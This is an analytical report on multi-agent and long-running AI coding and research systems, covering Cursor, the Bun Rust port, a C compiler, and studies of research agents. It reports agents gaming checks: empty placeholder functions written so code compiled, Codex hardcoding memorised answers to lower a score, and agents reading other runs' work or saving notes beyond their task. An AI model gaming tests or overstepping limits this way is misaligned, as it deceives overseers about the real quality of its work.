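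The systems may not have had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues state that every system used about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. They also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams, although both succeeded about 46% of the time. These figures are consistent only if the successes-per-token figure includes tokens that the 4,800 figure leaves out. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses look worse and their gains on financial analysis less impressive.

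The attempts were also short, with a single agent needing about seven turns on average, while an overnight run can take thousands of steps. Few of these tasks would fill a modern context window, so the study hardly tests the main reason for using sub-agents.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb, based on their data, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than they suggest when they call it their most robust finding. The result that passed their strictest test shows mainly that tasks where single agents do well are also easier for teams, and the result that measures whether extra agents help less on such tasks failed it. The rule also has exceptions in the table. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time, and centralised teams lost on Terminal-Bench,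 where single agents succeeded only 34% of the time.

On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with a weak lead agent and strong sub-agents did better than teams with a strong lead and weak sub-agents. Anthropic's research system uses the opposite arrangement, with its strongest model in the lead. The finding comes from a single benchmark, but it is a reason to check the results before saving money on sub-agents.

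### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, and are not error rates. The difference in failure rates was far smaller. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the 53% for single agents.

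In an independent team, one agent's mistake goes straight into the final answer. In a centralised team, the lead agent can compare the results before combining them. Agents working alone overlooked information established earlier at a rate of 16–25%, compared with 24% in independent teams and 8% in centralised ones. If Yan's argument is right, teams should make more of these omissions, but lead agents that checked the work apparently caught many of them, at least in short tasks.

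Communication between sub-agents also caused failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over who does what. These failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for the number of turns that a team of n agents needs:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Three agents need about 24 turns and six need about 69, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. Most of the data come from teams of up to four, so the figure for six is an extrapolation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in application-building tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while total tokens kept rising as the team grew. But this only measures token use, and the best team size for correct code could be different.

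### A single agent with an equal budget

Tran and Kiela (April 2026) controlled the budget more directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same maximum number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions, such as who governed a film director's birthplace in the year a certain film came out, required linking several facts. A single agent could use the whole budget, while a team had to divide it among its members.

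The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions. In the "divided question" design, agents answer separate parts of the question and another agent combines the answers, much as in Anthropic's system. Debate, in which two agents answer and then criticise each other, was the most consistently strong team design.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Divided question | Debate |
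|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 32% | 37% |
| 500 | 39% | 34% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 37% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 40% | 42% |

The single agent had the highest average at every token budget except 100, although debate was close behind. At 100 tokens, the models can hardly reason at all. The teams' advantage there came mostly from Google's Gemini models, whose software doesn't enforce the limit reliably, so a team can get more thinking out of the same nominal budget by calling the model several times.

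Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y. Messages can leave out or distort facts from C, but they can't add any. An agent that makes perfect use of C therefore does at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

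Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, so the researchers deliberately damaged the text. When they replaced 30% of it with random tokens, the single agent still did better. At 70%, a team that worked through the question in steps did clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Old test results and files that turned out not to matter are more like those sentences than like random tokens, though an overnight run collects far more of them.

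The theorem also assumes that one agent can hold everything the team has seen. That was true in this experiment, where the agents reasoned without tools. In Anthropic's system, the sub-agents fetch new pages, and together they may read more than fits in one context window. The experiment therefore gives a good reason not to split up a problem that fits in a single agent's context window. It doesn't show how a single agent would compare with a team on an hours-long search or coding task if both had the same budget.

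### Cursor's experiment with hundreds of agents

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried much larger teams of agents on real programming projects. Its engineers first gave all agents equal roles, according to Lin's January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

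Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and some changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents progressed only as fast as two or three would, because most of them were waiting. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected a change if the file had been altered since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now made small, safe changes instead of taking on hard problems from beginning to end, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

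Separate roles solved most of these problems. Planners explored the code, created tasks and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it and added its changes to the shared code, without talking to other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but removed it because it held up the work. The workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

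The arrangement avoids much of the overhead that Kim and colleagues measured, because a new worker doesn't have to communicate with all the others. It resembles the design Yan recommended three months later, in which a manager splits up the work, other agents do it, and the manager combines the results. But Cursor let hundreds of agents write to the same code at once, which Yan still advises against. Lin reports few conflicts between their changes. That probably means the agents seldom edited the same lines, but they could still have used different rounding rules in different files without causing a conflict.

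According to Lin, the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the harness or the model. Getting the agents to coordinate well and stay focused took extensive experimentation. He doesn't give the wording or a comparison, so this is an engineer's judgement, much like Anthropic's view that instructions were its main way to improve sub-agents.

### What a million lines of code can show

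For its largest demonstration, Cursor had the agents build a web browser from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Willison had predicted days earlier that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029 (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026).

The volume of code shows that hundreds of agents can keep adding to one project for days without blocking each other, which agents in Cursor's earlier designs could not do. It is a poor measure of the browser's quality, because duplicated or unnecessary code also raises the line count, and a good engineer might solve the same problem in far fewer lines. The count itself is uncertain, since Yan gives the browser's size as 200,000 lines. The two figures may include different files, but neither post explains the difference.

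Lin reports no independent tests of the browser and no comparison with a smaller team or a single agent. The experiments used trillions of tokens in all, so a single agent with the same budget could have made a great many attempts. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor and OpenAI, whose models powered the agents, regard the experiment as a hint that AI will soon take on entire projects, though both companies sell products for that purpose.

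Yan also objects that the browser and similar demonstrations have a simple goal that software can verify, which most real projects lack. A browser should display pages the way existing browsers do, and the agents that rewrote Bun had an existing test suite to pass. The shop has no such reference for how a new invoice page should look or what should happen to disputed invoices.

Cursor's other projects are better evidence of useful work, because they changed software the company uses. In one, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor accepted the code for an upcoming product. In another, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's editor to a different programming framework, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated tests and early checks, but Lin writes that it still needs careful review. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would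 need about 13 working weeks to read just the added lines.

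## How one engineer supervised the rewriting of Bun

Cursor's browser was a demonstration, but a few months later agents wrote about as much code for Bun, which many developers already relied on. Bun runs, builds and tests software written in JavaScript. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he had agents translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days.

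*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the main account of the project. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

He wanted to leave Zig because of memory bugs. A Zig programmer has to specify where the program releases each piece of memory. Bun kept releasing memory too early, twice or never, so it leaked memory and sometimes crashed. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes.

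### The old program as a specification

A port is a rewrite that should behave exactly like the original. Bun's original code was 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. An agent that didn't know how a function should treat an empty file could look at the old function, so nobody had to foresee the question or be awake to answer it.

Bun also had an unusually large test suite, which makes 1,386,826 checks on one Linux system. Its developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against either version.

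Sumner left the agents few design decisions. He told them to port everything at once, keep the structure of the old code and leave improvements for later. Keeping the structure also made the result easier to review, since a reader could compare the old and new files side by side.

Rust requires code to make clear which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and the old code didn't settle how to express its memory handling that way. Sumner spent about three hours discussing such translations with Claude, which turned the conversation into a porting guide. The guide ran to 600 lines, according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Among other rules, it banned certain libraries and required agents to leave a note wherever Rust had forced them to rearrange the original logic.

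Other agents then recorded how long the memory for every field of every data structure had to last. Two reviewing agents checked each proposal. A further round of review checked this list against the guide for contradictions, and Sumner read the material himself. He then tried the whole procedure on three files before starting on the other 1,445.

### How Sumner supervised 64 agents

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that assigned one kind of job to agents. Typically, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows and didn't see the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each.

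For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the workflows and read their output. When he found a mistake, he had Claude change the instructions in the loop instead of fixing the code by hand, because dozens of other agents might be making the same mistake.

| Stage | What went wrong | What Sumner changed |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the files | Within two minutes, agents ran commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished edits | He banned those commands, along with all slow ones |
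| Making the code compile | Agents replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders, and defended workarounds in long comments | He told reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it |
| Running the tests | Stress tests used up the machine's resources | He had the operating system limit memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times |

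The three-file trial could hardly have revealed the first problem, which arose only when many agents shared one copy of the project. The second came from an incomplete instruction. Sumner had asked for code that compiled, and the agents' placeholders, which were empty functions, met that requirement. A person reading the output could see that they missed the purpose of the request, which the compiler couldn't check. After Sumner changed the instruction, the placeholders stopped within a few hours.

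Part of the work ran unattended. Gergely reports that agents fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m. while Sumner and his team slept. There were about 16,000 errors. The job suited unattended work because the compiler gives the file and line of each error, and the agents could work on many files at once.

Even so, the work progressed unevenly overnight. Sumner's log lists only 21 commits, or recorded changes, between five and nine in the morning, compared with 695 in the busiest hour of the project. He blames the irregular pace on a disk setting he had forgotten to raise. That setting may also have caused the lull before nine, when nobody was awake to notice the problem.

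### What passing the tests showed

The first version to compile crashed on startup. Once it ran, the agents worked through the test suite, first on Sumner's machine and then on Bun's test servers. In the first run on the servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 still failed. On 14 May, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried several commands by hand and accepted the code. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests.

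The engineer had read much of the new code next to the old, but not all of it. At 500 lines an hour, reading the million added lines would take about 2,000 hours. For the code he hadn't read, he relied on the tests and on the reviewing agents, whose work he sampled.

In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents were poor reviewers. The agents that reviewed Bun's new code had an advantage, because they could compare it with old code that did the same job. Sumner shows three faults that they caught, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. He doesn't report how many faults they missed or how often they raised false alarms.

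Some faults got past both the reviewers and the tests. By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code did a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes, and that step always ran. The agents translated the assertion into a kind that Rust leaves out of released versions, so live page reloading worked for Bun's developers but sometimes failed for users.

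Another regression came from a placeholder. An agent had entered 64 for a value that should have been 2,048 and left a comment that the right value would come in a later phase. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit.

The tests could also be too strict. One passed only if Bun gave an error when reading a file with 25,000 levels of nested tables, because the old version ran out of memory space on such a file. The Rust version used less space and read the file without an error, so it failed the test. An agent told only to "make the tests pass" might have restored the old limitation.

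### What the port cost

At Anthropic's public prices, the work before the merge cost about $165,000. Gergely points out that these prices include a profit margin, so Anthropic paid less. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, but he says the team would never have started such a project because it would have meant a year without other improvements.

The figure leaves out Sumner's time and everything after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review by an automated tool. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't fully check how the program uses memory. A commenter in the Zig forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that the money bought a literal translation and that a proper Rust version will cost more. Sumner had planned a literal translation, but three engineers working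 for a year might have delivered something more finished.

### Results since the merge

Claude Code began using the Rust version in June. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, had struggled with memory leaks and database connections that failed after a paused machine resumed. One of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version passed tests for these problems. In Sumner's test, the last Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory after building a project 2,000 times in a row, and the Rust version was using 609 MB.

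The first stable release in Rust, version 1.4, came out on 20 August 2026. Bun (2026) claims more than 2,900 fixes for it, but that total covers everything since version 1.3.0. Sumner's count from July is a better measure of the port's effect. He counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that were fixed in the Rust version.

Nobody appears to have published an equally clear count of later faults caused by the port. Bun says version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues in early September, but doesn't separate old faults from new ones. Two regressions fixed in version 1.4.2 were introduced in 1.4.1, according to Bun, so they don't count against the port. A digest of code changes, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 security fixes in the week of the merge, but some or all of those faults may have come from the Zig version. The 19 regressions therefore remain the best figure,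 although the person who ran the project counted them before the stable release.

It is also too early to judge how easy the code is to maintain. Sumner finds it very similar to the old code, most of which agents had also written. He says in *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* that the team hadn't typed code themselves for many months.

### Whether the tests deserved this trust

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, raises the most serious objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asks why anyone should trust a test suite to catch faults in a million new lines of code when it had missed so many in the old code. He also argues that Bun's developers could have made some of the size and speed improvements without leaving Zig. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner long before the port, but his question doesn't depend on their dispute.

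Part of the answer is that tests for a port only have to show that two programs behave alike, which is easier than showing that either is correct. They can't expose a fault that both versions share, and the agents copied at least one from the Zig code. The Rust compiler also checks for memory faults independently of the tests, except in unsafe blocks. But Kelley is right about behaviour that no test covers, and the 19 regressions are examples of it.

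### A compiler built from scratch

An earlier Anthropic project had a reference program but no old code to translate. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor.

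The agents had no leader. Each one picked a task, claimed it by creating a text file, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and ended its session. The harness then started a new agent in its place.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the other feedback the agents received. He warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect. He had a milder form of this problem late in the project, when new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that blocked such changes.

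Linux caused a different problem. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on its own. Building Linux was one huge test, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler:

1. The harness compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting system worked, the fault wasn't in that selection.
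3. If it failed, the harness compiled some of the selected files with GCC as well, to narrow down the fault.

The agents could then look for different bugs in different files. GCC had split one pass-or-fail result into many smaller ones, much as the compiler errors did for Bun.

The finished compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but its programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Its output for one part of Linux's start-up code on standard PC processors was also too large, at over 60 kB against a limit of 32 kB, so the agents had it call GCC for that part instead. Linux still started, so a test that checked only for that would have missed the problem.

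Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, was generally impressed by the code. Lattner expects AI to take over more of the work of rewriting and translating software, and design to matter more. Carlini was less comfortable with the result and warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

### The same change in many programs

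Both projects concentrated a lot of attention on one program, whereas Spotify uses agents to make similar changes across thousands of software components, whose tests vary in quality. *Background Coding Agents*, a December 2025 post on Spotify's engineering blog, describes two layers of checks. Software first builds and tests the changed component. A second model then compares the change with the original request and can reject it, mostly because the agent has done more than it was asked.

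The second model rejected about a quarter of the sessions, and the agents corrected their work in about half of those cases. Spotify hadn't yet measured how often these rejections were right. The company worries most about changes that pass the tests but are wrong, because a person reviewing thousands of similar changes can easily miss one. Nobody can study every component for 11 days, as Sumner could with a single program.

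### Work without a reference program

Gergely names three conditions for repeating Sumner's result: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, a very strong test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot before knowing whether the attempt will work. Most new features don't meet the second condition because nobody has written tests for them yet.

The programmer Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks that sceptics overstate the importance of the old version of Bun, and that AI can produce complex, reliable software wherever people can build a system to verify it and give proper direction. Carlini's project partly supports this view, because Carlini had to find or write many of the tests himself. But C compilers have public test suites and GCC to compare against. Someone inventing a product would have to decide what it should do before they could use the methods that worked for Bun.

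Those methods can still help in other projects. A team can write a guide, try it on a few files, separate authors from reviewers and correct the instructions when agents repeat a mistake. But those projects lack an easy and fairly reliable way to check whether the result is right. They therefore depend more on people reading the output, and people can't read a million lines in 11 days.

Many tasks fall in between, including the shop's switch to a new billing service. The old system produced an invoice for every past order. Before she goes home, the developer could save a few hundred orders with their invoices and require the new code to produce the same totals and tax. The agent could run that comparison all night, and she could hold back another hundred orders to check in the morning. This would settle the rounding rule without her having to remember it, but it wouldn't settle what the agent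 should do with the forty disputed invoices.

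## How much human help AI research agents needed

Sumner could check Bun's new code against a large test suite, but researchers often can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. Even so, AI companies use agents for a growing share of their own research and publish figures on how much people contribute to it. Outside researchers have tested agents on research tasks with little or no guidance.

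### How often OpenAI's researchers stepped in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, the company's researchers intervened at least once in more than half of their coding agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task. Fortune (2026) wrongly reports them as the time the agents took.

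OpenAI doesn't define "intervention", which could mean rescuing an agent from a serious mistake, answering its question or asking for something extra. Claude Code users, for example, interrupted the agent to supply missing facts or to do the next step themselves.

The figure also depends on which tasks OpenAI counted. A model judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI included only tasks with a known outcome. That probably favours tasks with a clear result, such as repairing a failed training run, over tasks such as deciding which idea to pursue. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

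The share of successful tasks in which people intervened can't show how many would have failed without help. Suppose 100 tasks succeeded and people intervened in 55 of them. Without help, the agents would have completed between 45 of those tasks, if every intervention rescued a failing run, and all 100, if none was necessary. The share also leaves out failed tasks, some of which a person might have saved.

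OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. It announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning was only a tiny part of their output.

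### What Claude "leads" at Anthropic

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, so the figure, called the R&D Automation Index, doesn't mean that 26% of the work needed no human help. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the index.

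The two companies' figures are not comparable because OpenAI's covers successful tasks of one estimated length, while Anthropic's covers its research and development as a whole. A project could count towards both figures if Claude led it and a person corrected Claude twice.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure who decided what the code should do. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, users made most of the planning decisions.

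In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), notes that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and concludes that the evidence did not adequately support it. Besides the small sample, METR objected to the survey's wording and to Anthropic's neglect of the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaces researchers.

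Those objections concern the survey, not the later index. But outsiders have little other evidence. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

### Two ways to improve a score

Outside studies are much smaller, but they publish more detail. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) let agents work unattended on a problem from their own app, which checks whether people can recite the Quran from memory. Speech recognition turns each recording into text. The agents had to write a program that identifies the verses, divides the text between them and rejects recordings that contain no recitation.

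The score was the sum of the errors on these three jobs, so 0 was perfect. The agents started from a program that rejected everything and scored 2. They changed the program, measured the score, kept the change if the score improved and undid it otherwise. Each run was limited to an hour or 30 experiments, whichever came first.

The main comparison had twelve runs in two rounds. Each round had three runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and three of Codex with GPT-5.5. In the first round, the score covered all 258 recordings, and the list of failures the agents saw included the correct verses.

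| First round | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Final score (lower is better) | 0.062–0.088 | 0.005–0.010 |
| Experiments | 12–13 | 16–30 |
| Verse numbers written into the program | 0 | 19–41 |

All six runs arrived at the same general method. After 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead, and it gained most of its lead afterwards by adding special cases for individual recordings. One of its programs matched a single garbled transcript directly to the right verse. A few of the verse numbers may have had a legitimate use, but many were memorised answers.

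The instructions did not forbid this. They set a lower score as the goal and only advised the agents to choose the simpler of two equally good solutions. Claude Code refused to write special cases for single recordings, although this made its score worse. The team wanted a program that would work for future users, but the score measured only how well the program handled these 258 recordings.

### What changed when some recordings were hidden

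Before the second round, the researchers made four changes:

- The agents worked with 151 recordings, and the researchers kept the other 107 for a final test.
- The list of failures no longer included the correct verses.
- The instructions told both agents about the hidden recordings and warned that memorised answers would not carry over.
- Each run had its own copy of the project, with no access to other runs.

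The last change followed an early attempt in which Codex read another agent's unfinished solution through the project's shared history. Claude had also twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded and repeated the affected attempts from this round.

None of the six new programs contained memorised verse numbers. Since all four changes were made at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Withholding the correct verses probably accounts for much of the improvement, because Codex had used them to write its special cases.

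Codex did better than the researchers had predicted. On the hidden recordings, its average error for identifying and dividing verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code. With rejection errors included, Codex's average rose to 0.251, while Claude Code's stayed at 0.121. The entire increase came from one recording that a Codex program wrongly accepted as recitation. The hidden set contained only two recordings without recitation, so each was worth half a point.

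The same weakness inflates the study's most striking result. The best agent-written program scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings, about ten times better than the 0.760 scored by the program the team had built by hand over several months. But one wrongly accepted recording accounted for 0.5 of that 0.760. On the other two jobs, the agent's program was still about three times better, and the team now uses it in its app.

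People gave no help during these runs, but they did a lot of work before and after. They labelled the recordings, found the memorised answers by reading the code, and redesigned the test. Both agents also reported that one label looked wrong, and a person confirmed that it was.

For the shop's developer, the study is a reason to store the hundred orders she holds back somewhere the agent can't read them.

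### Ten weeks with one research agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that worked for about ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition network. The network had to follow an unusual restriction, so the agent couldn't copy a standard design. The agent proposed one change at a time, trained the network, and kept the change only if accuracy beat the previous best. It tried about 100 changes and used roughly 2,400 hours of GPU time.

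The agent's first 42 experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 95.1%, and the first change alone added 21.4 percentage points. Only six of the last 29 of these experiments improved on the best result, by an average of 0.17 points. Nearly all of the 42 experiments changed settings, such as the learning rate, rather than the network's code.

The researchers then added a rule to the brief requiring the agent to cite an earlier result for each proposal or state that the idea was its own extrapolation.

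| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 42 | 21 |
| Experiments that changed code | 5% | 76% |
| Different papers cited | 0 | at least 24 |
| Experiments that beat the best result | 36% | 38% |
| Average gain when successful, without the first change | 0.29 points | 0.19 points |

Besides the rule, the researchers also gave the agent tools for searching the literature, explicitly permitted changes to the code and encouraged new mechanisms. Permission to change the code might alone explain much of the shift, although the paper lists code editing among the agent's original tools.

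The overall success rate hardly changed, but 38% is nearly double the 21% success rate of the 29 experiments before the rule. Some of the accepted gains may be due to chance, because the agent usually trained each version only once and accepted improvements as small as 0.01 points. Accuracy reached 96.6%, but that figure is probably a little too high because it was measured on the same images used to decide which changes to keep.

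Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's caution mainly to the rule that it could keep only changes that improved the result. Under this rule, the agent had to reject two changes that each did harm alone, even if they would have helped together. It also couldn't return to an older design and develop that instead. The researchers didn't test this explanation by trying another rule.

The agent was also cautious in ways the rule doesn't explain. After a bold idea failed, it proposed small changes for several turns, even when the brief allowed another bold attempt. In the last phase, which used a much larger image collection, it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another variation on the current one. Eighteen experiments raised accuracy by only 0.26 points, and the researchers ended the programme.

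### How much supervision the agent had

The paper lists nine human interventions over the ten weeks, from issuing the first brief to ending the programme. The interventions included the citation rule, a reminder to retune the settings for a harder set of images, and a list of five possible research directions. The agent chose and carried out the individual experiments.

According to an appendix, someone spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for failures and unblocking the agent. If every day was active, that would total 70 to 140 hours. A count of interventions can therefore make an agent seem much more independent than it was.

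Safdar and Saadeldin write that they almost always fixed failures by editing the instructions, not by changing the model, but their detailed list of fixes also includes software changes. When the agent stopped too early, they told it to end its turn after submitting a job and added a program to wake it when the job finished. When it misread the state of the job queue, they gave it a tool with simpler output. When it tried to train networks on a shared login computer, they wrote a script to block the command. As with the deleted database and inbox, a written prohibition was less reliable than software that enforced it.

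People can also help by correcting an agent's misunderstanding of a request. *From Experiments to Decisions* (Cheng, 2026) describes a competition in which agents wrote small programs for 400 puzzles. The person in charge steered the process but did not review individual solutions. When this person asked for a schedule that wouldn't neglect any puzzle, the agent set up a three-day rotation. The person had to correct the schedule because they wanted every puzzle covered before an imminent deadline.

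### Two research questions with no score to improve

The recitation and image-recognition agents could use a numerical score to judge every change. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no such score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents tried to answer them without seeing the papers, and an author of each paper then reviewed the agent's version.

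One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound only when changes in the data make its predictions less accurate.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 for model use, further credit for GPUs, and five days to work. People intervened three times, to work around a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline to six days, and ask for a more readable version of the papers. Nobody told the agents which ideas to pursue.

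The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They did not get stuck in an endless series of errors, although nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey question before the test had expected them to. The original authors found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early ones.

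Both authors nevertheless rejected the results. The personality paper received a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

### Judgements that the instructions left to the agents

The instructions called for a paper good enough for a top conference and included the form its reviewers use, but they couldn't specify every decision such a paper requires.

| Decision | What the agents did | What the original authors objected to |
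|---|---|---|
| When failed attempts prove something | Tried a few signals inside TabPFN, then claimed that no such signal would help | A few failures don't rule out all the other possibilities |
| Which examples to study | Picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful" | There was no principled reason for choosing these traits |
| What to measure | Trained models on text typical of a trait, then counted words typical of that trait | The measure could make control over the trait look better than it was |
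| What makes the result useful | Described how traits are arranged in the model's weights | It was unclear what anyone could do with this that existing methods couldn't |

The word count is like the score in the recitation study, except that the agent chose this measure itself. A model can use more cheerful words without having a more cheerful personality in any broader sense. The count goes up either way, so someone studying personality would have to notice the difference.

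The agents also had trouble deciding which criticism mattered most. A separate AI reviewer read their drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made, including the doubt about counting words. But it listed these objections among many minor points, and the agents mostly responded with caveats and narrower claims. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good this reviewer was, since it might have rejected a strong paper too.

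Neither agent started over with a new approach. The TabPFN agent dismissed six ideas within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper about why they didn't work. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had no good answer. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Other failures occurred even though the agents had the instructions they needed. The agents exceeded the stated page limit, and one never used the paid review it was supposed to request. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents lost track of these rules as their sessions grew and were compacted by the harness.

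Agents do much better at reproducing research than at original research, possibly because the original researchers have already decided what to test, how to measure it and when the evidence is sufficient. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can obtain a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic, success on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum within fifteen months.

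### How much the two rejections prove

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred their own approach. Both reviewers were co-authors of the study, and some members of its core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and much of the other material so that others could check their judgement.

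The study did not compare the agents with human researchers. Six days is a short time to produce a conference paper, and a person starting from the same question might also have failed. But more time probably would not have helped these two papers, because the agents stopped looking for new ideas so early.

The software may have contributed to the failures. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and the agent lost part of its context each time. To check whether the harness had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent found a more realistic set of data, but again made no original contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models may be better at original research and at budgeting.

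OpenAI's figures are consistent with these results because the company claims success on well-defined tasks under human direction, whereas the agents in this study had to define much of the task themselves.

The study also can't show how much guidance would have been enough, because none of the three interventions concerned the research itself. After five hours, a researcher could have told the personality agent to try its other two methods while it still had most of its time and money. The timing experiments suggest that such corrections help most when they come early. To test this, researchers could give several agents the same question, give some of them an hour of expert advice on the first day, and have reviewers grade all the papers without knowing which agents had received advice.
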